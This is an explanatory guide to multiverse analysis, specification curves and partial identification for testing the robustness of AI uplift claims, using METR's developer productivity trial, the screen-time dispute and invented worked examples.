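# Multiverse and Specification-Curve Analysis of AI Uplift Claims

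## What AI uplift claims say, and how their robustness is tested

An AI uplift claim states how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. The task may be ordinary, such as fixing a software bug, or dangerous, such as a laboratory procedure that could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers usually support the claim with an experiment and report one headline number. That number depends on decisions it doesn't show, including what resources the people without AI had, how to score the results, whom to exclude, and which statistical model to fit. Researchers can use multiverse analysis, specification curves and partial identification to find out how much the result depends on those decisions and on gaps in the data.

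A trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, shows how much analytic choices can change an estimate. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reproduced that figure from METR's public data. Averaging the times differently gave 24%, and also leaving out an adjustment for each task's expected length gave 34%, a figure Becker and colleagues had reported too. All three estimates come from the same 246 tasks by the same 16 developers, and none contains an arithmetic error.

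### The parts of a claim

*Uplift* is the change that access to an AI system causes in people's performance, compared with a stated baseline. It can be negative, as it was in METR's study. The *baseline* is the condition that researchers compare AI access with, and it needs a fuller description than "no AI". METR's developers could still use search engines when AI was off limits, and some search engines run AI in the background. Researchers studying a dangerous task might give the comparison group the whole internet or only a few textbooks, and the same model's uplift could be quite different in each case.

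The strongest evidence for a causal claim of this kind comes from a *randomized trial*. Researchers randomly assign people or tasks to a *treatment arm*, which gets AI, or a *control arm*, which gets the baseline. Apart from AI, the arms then differ only by chance, though chance can still make them uneven in a small trial. METR randomized tasks, so each developer did some with AI allowed and some without. The tasks in the AI arm were slightly longer, according to forecasts the developers made before the assignment, and the 19% figure includes a correction for this.

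An *estimand* is the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate, defined by the effect, outcome, population and baseline. METR's data can be used to estimate at least two. One is the proportional change in time on a typical task, which Lijo measures with geometric means. The other is the change in average hours, which gives long tasks more weight and is probably what a manager who pays by the hour wants to know. With the forecast correction, the first is 19% and the second is 24%.

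A *specification* is one complete set of analysis choices, and it yields one estimate. A single estimand can have many specifications. For the typical task, the estimate is 19% with the forecast correction and 23% without it. For average hours, it is 24% with the correction and 34% without it. The estimand is the same within each pair but differs between pairs, so the 19% and 24% need not match.

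Published estimates usually come with a *confidence interval*. If a study were repeated many times, 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. METR (2026) gives an interval of +2% to +39% for the 19% slowdown. This interval is calculated under a single specification, so it doesn't reflect the chance that another competent analyst would have handled the data differently.

### Productivity and dangerous capability

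Researchers use the word "uplift" mainly in studies of work, where it refers to productivity, and in AI safety, where it usually refers to the extra ability a model gives to someone who wants to do harm, especially with chemical or biological weapons. Organizations define the term differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 proposal for common standards, contrasts a RAND paper, which counts any increase in human performance from AI access, with the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), which asks how bad actors might use AI to carry out harmful tasks. According to the proposal, OpenAI has also used the word for differences between one model version and the next, which need not involve human performance.

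Productivity estimates inform what firms buy and how they staff projects. METR is also interested in them because faster software development could speed up AI research. Estimates of dangerous capability inform decisions about whether to release a model, as well as safety thresholds, the levels of capability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, many thresholds refer to increases in human capability but leave unclear whether the human in the comparison already has AI. The choice of baseline alone could then determine whether a model crosses the threshold.

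The more harmful error also differs between productivity claims and claims about dangerous tasks. A firm that overestimates a productivity gain wastes money and may eventually notice the mistake. With dangerous tasks, false reassurance is the greater worry. A small trial with noisy scores will often find no statistically significant difference even when the model does help, and a developer may read that result as evidence of safety. A finding of "no uplift" therefore needs the same scrutiny as a large positive one.

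### The garden of forking paths

An analyst can reach a fragile result without any dishonesty. The statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, set out the argument by distinguishing four ways of testing a hypothesis on data *y*:

1. There is only one possible test, T(*y*), and the analyst runs it.
2. Many tests are possible, and the analyst commits to one before seeing the data. This is T(*y*; φ), where φ stands for all the choices about exclusions, transformations, control variables and comparisons.
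3. The analyst looks at the data, makes sensible choices in light of them, and runs one test: T(*y*; φ(*y*)).
4. The analyst runs many tests and reports the best: T(*y*; φ_best(*y*)).

Gelman and Loken think that most researchers run a single test, chosen after seeing the data, rather than the many tests that accusations of "p-hacking" or "fishing" imply. That choice can still make the p-value misleading. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. It covers data sets that never occurred, so it depends on how the analyst would have analyzed them. If other data would have led to a different analysis, the published p-value doesn't mean what it appears to mean, even if the analyst ran only one analysis.

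Their hypothetical example is a mathematics test with problems about either health care or the military. The theory is that Democrats do better in one context and Republicans in the other. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women may be more sensitive to context. The researcher can also include or exclude independents. With choices like these, the researcher can reasonably connect the theory to a significant test for almost any result.

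The same thing could easily happen in an uplift trial. Suppose that half of a group of novices get a chatbot and the two arms finish with similar scores. The analyst then notices that six people in the AI arm barely opened it. Dropping them seems fair, since their scores reveal little about the chatbot, and without them the AI arm comes out ahead. Had it been ahead from the start, the analyst might never have checked the usage logs. (Dropping them also changes the estimand, from the effect of having access to the effect among people who use it, and it breaks the random assignment.)

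If there is no true effect, the chance that at least one of ten independent tests passes the 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An analyst who picks one of the ten after seeing the data can therefore have a false-positive rate of up to about 40%. Gelman and Loken say that multiplicity does little harm when effects are large, samples are big and measurement is precise, but trials with a few dozen participants seldom meet those conditions.

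### Where the methods came from

An early remedy from econometrics is extreme bounds analysis, which Edward Leamer proposed in 1983 for cases where nobody knows which control variables belong in a regression. The analyst varies the set of controls and reports the lowest and highest values of the coefficient of interest. If the two have opposite signs, the finding is fragile. This test is harsh because one badly chosen model can set an extreme.

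In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen et al. (2016) moved attention from the regression to the data that go into it. They note that researchers partly construct their data sets by sorting answers into categories and deciding whom to leave out. If several options are reasonable at each step, the same raw answers lead to many data sets, each with its own result. A *multiverse analysis* repeats the analysis on all of these data sets.

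Their example was a pair of studies by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius on whether women's fertility over the menstrual cycle affects their religiosity and politics. In both studies, single women reported less religiosity at high fertility and women in relationships reported more, with p-values of 0.012 and 0.004. Steegen et al. listed five choices behind the first study, which had 275 participants:

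- which cycle days count as fertile (five options);
- how to estimate the start of the next period (two);
- who counts as single (three);
- whether to exclude women with irregular cycles (three);
- whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates (two).

Where possible, they took the options from the original team's other papers, which made the options hard to call unreasonable. The options gave 180 combinations, of which 60 were inconsistent. Only 7 of the remaining 120 produced a significant result for religiosity. In the second study, with 502 participants, 88 of 210 combinations did.

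The exercise also traced much of the problem to one answer option on the questionnaire. "Dating or involved with only one partner" could describe a single woman or one in a committed relationship, and in the second study the results depended on how the analyst classified it. A clearer question would have cut the multiverse to 40 combinations in the first study and 70 in the second. Preregistration, the practice of publishing an analysis plan before the data arrive, prevents analysts from basing their choices on the data. But as Steegen et al. point out, the plan still covers only one set of choices, so readers don't learn what results the others would have produced.

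Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed a closely related method in *Specification Curve*, a 2015 working paper published in a journal in 2020. They describe analytic decisions as "simultaneously defensible, arbitrary, and motivated". The analyst identifies the specifications that are justified, valid and not redundant, plots their estimates in order of size with the choices behind each one marked below, and then runs a joint test of the whole set. Their best-known case is a study that found hurricanes with feminine names to be more damaging than those with masculine names. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, recount that this result did not hold up across other reasonable specifications. They list eight such methods, including Leamer's, and call them all multiverse analysis.

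Ordinary robustness checks tend to change one analysis choice and hold the rest fixed. Becker and colleagues, for instance, re-estimated METR's slowdown with four alternative estimators and found a slowdown each time. A multiverse analysis tests combinations of choices, so it can detect results that change only when two or three choices change together.

The economist Charles Manski developed partial identification separately, from around 1990, for problems in which the data cannot determine a single answer, however many observations there are. The analyst states some assumptions and derives the range of effects compatible with them and with the data, called the *identified set*. Weak assumptions give a wide range, and an analyst who wants a narrower one must state further assumptions.

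### Three kinds of uncertainty

These methods deal with different problems, and a claim can pass one test while failing another.

Sampling error is the uncertainty that comes from having observed these particular participants and tasks, with this particular random assignment. Confidence intervals describe it and larger samples reduce it, though the samples may need to be much larger. Lijo calculates that, with METR's level of noise, reliably detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 tasks instead of 246, and proportionally more developers.

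A larger sample does not reliably reduce uncertainty from analysis choices. In a much larger version of METR's trial, the estimates with and without the forecast correction would converge, because the chance difference between the arms would shrink. But the figures for the typical task and for average hours could still differ, because they are different estimands. Multiverse analysis and specification curves are suited to choices within one estimand. When analysts mix estimands, the spread of results becomes hard to interpret, because different research questions need not have the same answer. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman make this criticism of several published multiverses in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* They also warn against treating the share of specifications that agree as the probability that a claim is true, since the specifications were not drawn at random.

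Missing information is the hardest of the three, because no reanalysis can recover it. Some of it is missing by design: each task in METR's trial was done only once, with AI or without, so nobody knows how long the same task would have taken the other way. Lijo shows that the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. That range comes from partial identification and leaves out sampling error, which would widen it.

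Data can also be missing because participants choose which tasks to submit. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and found that some developers would not take part if it meant giving up AI on half their work. Of those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR still estimated a speedup of 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, though both intervals included zero. It thinks the true speedup is probably larger, since the missing tasks are the ones where developers expected AI to help most. That is a plausible judgment about the direction of the bias, but the experiment has no completion times for those tasks. Many specifications run on the submitted tasks could give similar estimates and all be wrong about the developers' work as a whole. Partial identification can bound their error, given a stated limit on how much the missing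 tasks differ from the rest.

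## Choosing which alternative analyses are defensible

The result of a multiverse analysis depends on which specifications the analyst includes. An analyst who includes only close variants of the published analysis will probably find it robust, but including enough bad specifications can make almost any finding look fragile. The usual standard is to include only *defensible choices*, meaning options that a competent analyst could justify for the same estimand without seeing the result.

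### Building the list

Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, give a step-by-step guide to multiverse analysis for researchers in any discipline. Their advice on building the list carries over to uplift studies, provided the analyst begins with a written estimand:

1. Write the claim as an estimand. "AI helps novices in the laboratory" might become the difference in the average number of steps completed correctly within a month, among everyone randomized, between people offered a named model plus the internet and people offered the internet alone.
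2. List every choice between the raw data and the headline number, including those the original researchers made without comment, such as accepting a software default.
3. List the options for each choice. Analysts can collect them from published studies, consult a panel of experts, or ask independent analysts (human or AI) to submit one preferred analysis each.
4. Exclude invalid options and record the reasons. Short and colleagues suggest asking whether an analysis would survive peer review if it were the only one in the paper.
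5. Remove combinations that don't work together. Aggressive outlier removal and a complex multilevel model may each be reasonable, but in a small sample the two together can produce unstable estimates.
6. Publish the list, with the exclusions and the reasons for them, before estimating any effects.

Without the last step, an analyst could quietly drop the specifications that give unwelcome results. Some checks of the data are harmless, such as checking whether two graders agree, because they reveal nothing about whether AI helped. Choosing the grader whose scores give the larger effect is risky, because a larger effect may come from bias in the measure.

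This step is harder for people reanalyzing a published study, because they already know the main result and may have seen the data. The psychologist Amy Orben notes in a thesis chapter, *Improving Transparency*, that nobody can convincingly show they haven't seen a data set that is freely available online. Reanalysts can still take alternative analyses from preregistered plans for similar trials, or ask someone who hasn't seen the results to list them.

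The estimand has to be specified first because even a small change to an analysis, such as using a slightly different sample, can change the quantity it estimates. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (Prallon, 2026) proposes a "robustness radius" to measure how far the estimands of the robustness checks are from the main analysis's estimand, allowing for sampling error and the correlation between the regressions.

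### Deciding whether options are interchangeable

Two options can both be defensible without being interchangeable. Short and colleagues mention tests that researchers score either by the proportion of correct answers or by d′, a statistic that corrects for a person's general tendency to answer "yes". Both scores are common in the literature, but they measure different things, so there is no reason to expect them to give the same result.

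Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Guide to the Multiverse*, offer a framework for judging this in advance. They sort analytic decisions into three cases:

- The options are equivalent ("Type E"). Nothing known beforehand suggests that they would give different answers, except by chance. They belong together in one multiverse.
- The options are not equivalent ("Type N"). Some are better justified than others for the effect in question. The analyst should use the better ones, and anyone curious about the rest should analyze them separately.
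- The analyst is uncertain ("Type U"). The options may well differ, but nobody knows enough to say which is better. The analyst should run them separately, as an exploration, and compare the results.

Del Giudice and Gangestad describe three reasons why options might not be equivalent, and all of them can arise in an uplift trial.

One choice is how to measure the outcome. Suppose four reviewers grade code written with and without AI, and each reviewer's grades correlate at 0.60 with the code's true quality. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's example, combining four such measures raises the correlation to 0.83. A true uplift of 0.50 standard deviations would then appear as about 0.42 with the average of the four reviewers, but only 0.30 with a single reviewer. (The difference in raw points would be the same on average, though a single reviewer's grades would give a wider interval.) An analyst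 who enters each reviewer's grades separately, as well as their average, adds four specifications that predictably understate the standardized effect.

Alternative analyses can also estimate different effects. AI access might help novices partly by encouraging them to make more attempts. A simple comparison of the two arms includes that benefit, while an analysis that adjusts for the number of attempts removes it. The number of attempts is a *mediator*, a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome, and adjusting for it changes the question to how much AI helps people who try equally often. Adjusting for a *collider*, a variable that both the treatment and the outcome affect, is also a mistake because it can create a false association or hide a real one. Participants' confidence at the end of a trial would be a collider if both AI access and success raised it.

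The remaining reason is precision, because exclusion rules can leave very different amounts of data. Del Giudice and Gangestad describe a study of social class and generosity in which the sample ranged from 114 to 300 people. METR estimated a 19% slowdown, with an interval of +2% to +39%. If an exclusion rule removed half the tasks and the estimate stayed at 19%, the interval would widen to roughly −4% to +48%, assuming independent tasks. The slowdown would no longer be statistically significant, even though the remaining data gave the same estimate.

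This framework still requires judgment. Rohrer and colleagues object that sorting the options depends heavily on the researcher's knowledge of the field and of statistics, and that uncertain cases will be common. In the worst case, researchers could call options equivalent because doing so supports their result. Del Giudice and Gangestad answer that researchers must publish their reasons for each classification so that others can dispute them. That helps readers who know the field, but experts may still disagree about the classifications.

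### Choices in an uplift study

The table below applies the framework to a hypothetical trial. The trial's estimand is the effect of offering developers a named AI model, compared with internet access without AI, on the average hours they need to finish assigned tasks to a set standard. The estimand covers the *full analysis set*, meaning everyone randomized, including people who dropped out. The *per-protocol set* contains only participants who followed the study plan closely enough.

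| Choice | Options that keep the estimand | Options that change the question |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None, once the estimand names the baseline | Comparing with textbooks only, or with an older AI model |
| Outcome | Two comparably accurate records of working time, such as screen recordings and editor logs | Number of tasks finished, quality of the work, or developers' own sense of their speed |
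| Quality standard | Different ways of combining graders' scores under the same rubric and pass mark | A higher or lower pass mark, or counting rough drafts as finished |
| Task exclusions | Different rules for removing recording errors, applied without knowledge of the arm | Dropping difficult, abandoned or unusually long tasks |
| Dropouts | Different methods of estimating the missing results of people who left | Analyzing only the people who finished |
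| Noncompliance | None: everyone stays in the arm to which they were randomized | The effect among people who used the AI, or the per-protocol set |
| Covariates | Adjusting or not adjusting for traits measured before randomization | Adjusting for anything AI access could change, such as the number of attempts |
| Time summary | Different estimators of the average in hours | Geometric means or medians |
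| Clustering | Different ways of allowing for the similarity of tasks by the same developer | Giving each developer equal weight instead of each task |
| Model version | None, if the estimand names one version | A newer version, or an average over several versions |

An option in the right-hand column may still be sensible. A safety team might care more about the AI's effect on people who used it than on everyone who had access, since a determined attacker would use it. The team can study that effect, but in a separate multiverse with its own estimand. An option's column also depends on the claim. If the headline claim were about typical tasks, geometric means would move to the middle column.

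Options in the middle column still need checking. Methods for estimating dropouts' results rest on different assumptions about why people left, and if nobody knows which assumption is right, the choice is uncertain in Del Giudice and Gangestad's sense. Editor logs may miss time spent reading or thinking, and if they do, screen recordings are better. When the estimand is a difference in average hours, adjusting for a pre-trial trait does not change it. But in a logistic regression, which researchers often use for pass-or-fail outcomes, adding a covariate can change what the odds ratio measures, even in a perfectly randomized trial.

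Task exclusions deserve particular suspicion because they can bias the estimate even when the same rule applies to both arms. If a rule drops tasks that took more than eight hours, and AI shortens some long tasks to seven, those tasks stay in the AI arm while comparable ones are dropped from the control arm, so the estimate understates the benefit. Rules based on information from before randomization, such as a forecast of the task's length, avoid this problem but still limit the claim to the tasks that remain.

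### How lists grow

Each new choice multiplies the number of specifications, so even a short list of choices can produce a large grid. Suppose the developer trial has three methods for estimating dropouts' results, three rules for recording errors, three sets of pre-trial covariates, two records of working time, two ways of modeling differences between developers, and two methods of calculating intervals. The full grid has 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 216 specifications. It has at most 108 distinct estimates, because the method of calculating an interval doesn't affect the estimate. If one record of working time is clearly worse than the other, dropping it cuts the grid to 108 specifications.

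Analysis choices that change the question also multiply the number of specifications. Adding two outcomes and a second baseline to an analysis with one of each increases 216 specifications to 1,296. Only a sixth of these address the original claim, although the larger number makes the analysis look more thorough.

Unjustified options have the same effect. Del Giudice and Gangestad calculate that if there are five choices with two options each, and only one option per choice is justified, then only one of the 32 analyses in the grid (3%) is justified. With three options per choice, it is one of 243 (0.4%). The median of such a grid is weak evidence about the effect of interest.

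They demonstrate the problem with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation raises depression with a true standardized effect of 0.20. Four blood markers measure inflammation, one of them poorly. An analyst who includes every available option has 19 ways to measure inflammation, 16 sets of covariates and four rules for outliers, which gives 1,216 specifications. The median estimated effect is 0.01, and only 27% of the estimates are statistically significant. A reader would reasonably but wrongly conclude that inflammation has no reliable effect on depression.

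Del Giudice and Gangestad then apply their own rules to the same data. They keep two combined measures of inflammation and three outlier cutoffs. For most covariates, the assumed causes of depression determine whether to adjust. The exception is fatigue, which might be a collider or a mediator, so they build two multiverses of six specifications each, one with adjustment for fatigue and one without. The six effects are all significant and between 0.14 and 0.16 without the adjustment, and between −0.04 and 0.01 with it. The outlier cutoff and the choice of inflammation measure hardly matter. A researcher without access to the simulation's code would need further evidence to determine whether fatigue is a collider or a mediator.

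A poorly chosen list of specifications can also make a claim look more robust than it is. Suppose an uplift claim holds under one treatment of dropouts and fails under another, so one of two specifications supports it. The analyst then runs the favorable treatment with five nearly identical outlier cutoffs, which can't be combined with the other treatment. Now five of six specifications (83%) support the claim, although the analyst has learned nothing new about the dropouts. If the cutoffs applied to both treatments, the share would stay at 50%, but "five of ten" might still impress a reader more than "one of two". Short and colleagues therefore recommend measuring and reporting how similar the data sets behind the specifications are.

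### The screen-time dispute

Careful analysts can reach very different conclusions from the same data. In 2019, Orben and Andrew Przybylski published a specification curve on digital technology and adolescent well-being, using three large surveys from the United States and Britain with a total of 355,358 participants. They found a negative association that explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being and considered it too small to justify a change in policy. In 2022, Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and two coauthors ran specification curves on the same three data sets and reported a substantial association between social media use and poor mental health among girls.

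Neither side had made a calculation error. Twenge, Haidt and their coauthors reproduced the earlier result when they used the original settings, with median standardized coefficients between −0.01 and −0.04. (A coefficient of −0.10 means well-being is a tenth of a standard deviation lower for each additional standard deviation of technology use.) When they used their own settings, which differed from the original ones in four ways, the medians for girls' social media use were between −0.11 and −0.24.

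The technology measures that Orben describes in *Improving Transparency* include hours of television and, in the British survey, whether the adolescent owned a computer. Twenge, Haidt and their coauthors instead looked at activities such as social media one at a time, and they analyzed girls and boys separately. Both changes alter the estimand, so both results can be correct. Technology use as a whole may have a tiny association with well-being among all adolescents while social media has a larger one among girls.

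The change to the control variables is harder to classify. Twenge, Haidt and their coauthors took potential mediators out of the controls, which had originally included how close adolescents felt to their parents. If heavy social media use weakens that bond and thereby reduces well-being, closeness is a mediator, and adjusting for it removes part of the association. But if distant parents cause both heavy use and low well-being, closeness is a confounder, and leaving it out exaggerates the association. It's hard to tell which account is right from a survey that asks about everything at the same time, so the choice is uncertain and calls for separate analyses.

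They also gave the well-being scales equal weight, whereas in the original analysis one scale with many subscales could dominate. Del Giudice and Gangestad raise a related objection to the 2019 study. Its specifications included more than 15,000 shortened measures of well-being, each a single questionnaire item or a combination of items. One of the full questionnaires has 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80, meaning that about 80% of the variation in its scores is signal and the rest is noise. They estimate the reliability of a single item at 0.14 and of a four-item combination at 0.39. If the noise is random, a single item would show a correlation only about 42% as large as the full questionnaire would. Including thousands of such measures therefore pulls the median estimate toward zero, even if social media use and well-being are related.

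Rohrer and colleagues cite the episode as a case where a multiverse failed to persuade because the two sides disagreed about which analyses belonged in it. The dispute has continued, and Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue in *Social media is harming adolescents* that the harm is large enough to cause changes in whole populations. The specification curves cannot establish that by themselves because they describe correlations.

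An uplift study could easily repeat the pattern. One analyst might pool every AI tool and every employee at a company and find almost no effect, while another might look only at coding assistants used by junior programmers and find a large one. Running several thousand specifications each would make both analyses look authoritative, but the analysts would still disagree about which question to ask.

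### Large grids and small ones

Some researchers would rather include too many analyses than too few. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*, ran every combination of common modeling choices for four topics: welfare spending, democratization, regional public services and trust in institutions. For welfare spending, they started with 18 explanatory variables, which can form 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 non-empty sets. They combined each set with seven groups of countries, three periods, six measures of welfare generosity, four ways of allowing for fixed differences between countries and years, and three types of standard error, for a total of 396,360,216 regressions.

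Most of the welfare variables were statistically significant in only 20% to 40% of the estimates, and almost all had many positive and many negative estimates. To find out which modeling choices mattered, Ganslmeier and Vlandas drew a regression at random, changed one choice, and checked whether the result moved between three categories, "positive and significant", "negative and significant" and "not significant". They repeated this 50,000 times for each variable. Changing the sample altered the category far more often than changing the control variables. The sample and the outcome measure also ranked above the controls in two other methods, including a neural network trained to predict the category from the modeling choices. Findings on institutional trust, which came from a much larger survey, were more stable.

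Katrin Auspurg, a sociologist at LMU Munich, replied that a few carefully argued models test robustness better than an enormous grid. According to LMU Munich's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), the reanalysis showed that crossing specifications mechanically and selecting them by model fit can greatly overstate uncertainty. Rohrer and colleagues add that many of the models were no longer justified once Auspurg had specified a clear estimand, and that those models accounted for much of the variation.

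Ganslmeier and Vlandas anticipated part of this criticism. They repeated their analysis twice, once without regressions whose explanatory variables were strongly correlated and once with only the best-fitting 10% of regressions, and the results barely changed. But good fit doesn't make a model suitable for estimating a causal effect. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulated data, fatigue has a correlation of 0.65 with depression, so including it would improve the fit considerably but also remove the true effect from the estimate.

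*Reply to Auspurg* (Ganslmeier and Vlandas, 2025) is stronger on who decides which analyses are justified. Researchers disagree about which countries should count in a test of a welfare theory, and they use several competing indices of democracy. Narrowing the list to one side's preferred models could hide the disagreement that a sensitivity analysis should expose. Ganslmeier and Vlandas also point out that, in an analysis of whether union membership raises social spending, over 65% of the coefficients in Auspurg's restricted set were insignificant. This percentage is less telling than the size and direction of the estimates, because a set of small samples can give similar positive estimates that are nearly all insignificant.

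In the finding about samples and outcomes, some of what Ganslmeier and Vlandas call model uncertainty could be ordinary variation between the answers to different questions. A different group of countries is often a different population, and a different welfare measure may be a different outcome. Their data were also observational, and they don't claim that their four topics represent the social sciences as a whole.

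A randomized uplift trial gives even more reason to look first at exclusions and outcomes. Randomization balances pre-trial traits on average, so adjusting for them should matter less than it does in a comparison of countries. It can still matter a lot in a small trial, as adjusting for forecast task length did in METR's trial.

Computing power no longer matters much in this debate, since Ganslmeier and Vlandas found that random samples from their grid closely reproduced the full results. The tighter limit is how much readers can take in. Linde and colleagues recommend a "mini-multiverse" of the most important combinations, which researchers should preregister because picking the important ones is itself a flexible choice. In one of their reanalyses, six decisions gave 144 combinations, few enough for a reader to inspect the options in a single table. An uplift trial would similarly have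 one short list of combinations per estimand, with separate lists wherever experts disagree about a choice that could reverse the answer.

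## Running a specification curve and reading the result

Once the list of specifications is final, most of the remaining work is mechanical. The analyst runs them all, sorts the estimates, and looks for the choices that separate high estimates from low ones. Interpreting the result is harder, and statisticians disagree about how much a specification curve can establish.

### From a list to a plot

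Building and testing a specification curve takes seven steps:

1. Run every specification and record the estimate, its confidence interval and the choices behind it. If there are too many to run, draw a random sample of a few thousand.
2. Convert the estimates to a common scale.
3. Sort them from lowest to highest and plot them in that order.
4. Under each estimate, mark which option the analyst used for each choice.
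5. Calculate summaries, such as the median, the range and the share of estimates above zero.
6. Compare the estimates option by option to find the choice that moves them most.
7. Run a joint test of the whole set.

The second step can take some thought because one regression may give hours saved, another a percentage, and a third an odds ratio. In their hurricane example, Simonsohn and colleagues had to compare a femininity rating from 1 to 11 with a male-or-female label. They calculated the difference in predicted deaths between the average rating of the male names and the average rating of the female names. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which covers finance research, instead divides each estimate by the published one, so that 1 means agreement and 0 means no effect.

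Even when all specifications share a unit, Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, require them to target the same quantity, or at least comparable ones.

An invented trial shows how the steps fit together. Forty programmers complete the same set of tasks, half of them with AI, and the company running the trial announces that AI "saves time". The analyst finds three choices with two options each. Time could mean elapsed time, from opening a task to submitting it, or active time, which leaves out breaks and waiting. The analysis could adjust for the programmers' speed before the trial or not. And the analyst could delete faulty recordings or repair them from backup logs. That makes eight specifications, shown here in order of the percentage of time saved:

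| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time saved** | −2% | −1% | 3% | 5% | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Elapsed time | | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Active time | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | |
| Adjusted for earlier speed | ● | ● | | | ● | ● | | |
| Not adjusted | | | ● | ● | | | ● | ● |
| Faulty recordings deleted | | ● | | ● | | ● | | ● |
| Faulty recordings repaired | ● | | ● | | ● | | ● | |

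A real specification curve has the same layout, with dots and intervals in place of the top row.

The median is 6%, and six of the eight estimates are positive. The *share supported* is the share of specifications whose estimates are statistically significant and have the same sign as the published one. If the company had published the 12% estimate, and only the 10% and 12% estimates were significant, the share supported would be two in eight.

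### Finding the choice that matters

The pattern of dots is more informative than the median. All four elapsed-time estimates are higher than all four active-time estimates, and the means of the two groups (9.5% and 1.25%) differ by 8.25 percentage points. Adjusting for earlier speed lowers the mean by 4.25 points, probably because the AI arm happened to get slightly faster programmers. The treatment of faulty recordings changes the mean by only 1.75 points.

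Comparing average estimates one choice at a time can hide interactions between choices. Adjustment lowers the elapsed-time estimates by 3 points on average but the active-time estimates by 5.5, and the only negative estimates come from specifications that combine active time with adjustment. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, propose finding such combinations with a decision tree. The algorithm splits the specifications into two groups by whichever choice makes the estimates within each group most alike. It splits those groups in the same way, then removes the branches that explain little.

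In the invented trial, the first split, between elapsed and active time, accounts for 75% of the variation in the estimates. Splitting the active-time group by adjustment brings the total to 91%. The estimates in the three resulting groups range from 7% to 12% for elapsed time, 3% to 5% for active time without adjustment, and −2% to −1% for active time with adjustment.

This shows that the company's claim was too vague. Elapsed time matters to a customer waiting for a feature, while active time matters to a manager who wants to know how much labor each task takes. AI could reduce elapsed time without much changing active time if, for example, programmers spent less time waiting for colleagues to answer questions. Under the admission rules for a multiverse, the two measures should have had separate curves from the start, but the joint curve is still useful because it exposes the ambiguity.

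A tree also helps when the grid is large. The full hurricane curve has 1,728 estimates, and Simonsohn and colleagues plotted only the most extreme ones and a random 200 of the rest. Linde and colleagues find even 144 specifications hard to read in this format. The common alternative, a density plot of the estimates, stays readable at any size but doesn't show the choices behind them. On a reduced hurricane grid of 144 specifications, Linde and colleagues' tree sorted the estimates into ten groups and explained 91% of the variation. Only one combination of choices consistently gave negative estimates. How much to prune the tree is a judgment, so they recommend either preregistering the threshold or disclosing that it was chosen after looking at the results. The tree cannot show whether an influential choice is valid.

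### Testing the estimates together

All eight estimates, six positive and two negative, come from the same 40 programmers and the same random assignment, so they aren't eight separate studies. If chance put faster programmers in the AI arm, most of the estimates rise together. If AI had no effect, eight independent estimates would all have the same sign less than 1% of the time, but eight near-copies of one regression would almost always do so.

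A joint test takes this overlap into account. In a randomized trial, the analyst can use a *permutation test*, which reassigns the treatment labels many times to see what results chance alone would produce. Suppose the invented trial had randomized 20 senior and 20 junior programmers separately, with half of each group getting AI. The test would go like this:

1. Keep every programmer's recorded times and earlier speed, but reassign the "AI" labels at random to ten seniors and ten juniors.
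2. Run all eight specifications on the relabeled data and record their median.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Count the medians that are at least as far from zero as the real one, which was 6%.

If 140 of the 1,000 reassignments give a median that extreme, p is about 0.14. In other words, if AI made no difference to anyone's times, about one assignment in seven would produce a result like this by luck. (Another 1,000 reassignments would probably give a value between 0.12 and 0.16.)

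The reassignment must follow the original design. In a trial that randomized tasks instead of people, the analyst would shuffle the labels among each programmer's own tasks. The analyst must also repeat every step that depends on the labels, such as selecting which traits to adjust for based on whether they differ between the arms.

A p-value of 0.14 does not show that AI has no effect, since a trial with 40 people can easily miss one. Zero may also be the wrong value to test for a safety claim, where it is more useful to ask whether the data rule out an uplift large enough to worry about. To test a constant time saving of 15%, the analyst can divide the AI arm's times by 0.85, which undoes the hypothesized saving, and then run the same permutation test. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the data are hard to reconcile with a 15% saving for everyone.

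Some researchers skip the reassignment and treat specifications as if they were independent. *Theta beta ratio in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder using a multiverse analysis*, a study of brain activity, ran 576 specifications for each effect of interest and used a binomial test to check whether more than 5% of them were significant. For subsets of 288 specifications, the threshold was about 7.6%. That threshold is too low if the specifications overlap. If the 288 consisted of 12 independent groups of 24 near-identical analyses, a single significant group would put the share at 8.3%. With a 5% false-positive rate per group, at least one group would be significant 46% of the time when there was no effect.

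For studies without random assignment, such as a comparison of companies that did and didn't adopt AI, shuffling labels isn't justified. Analysts can instead use a *bootstrap*, which draws new samples from the data. Following the steps in *Tone in politics is not systematically related to macro trends*, the analyst first subtracts each specification's estimated effect from the outcome, so that the remaining effect is zero. The analyst then draws rows at random with replacement and reruns every specification on those same rows. After 500 such samples, the p-value is the share of samples with at least as many significant results as the real data. This accounts for sampling error but not confounding. If better-run companies adopt AI first, every specification may be wrong in the same direction.

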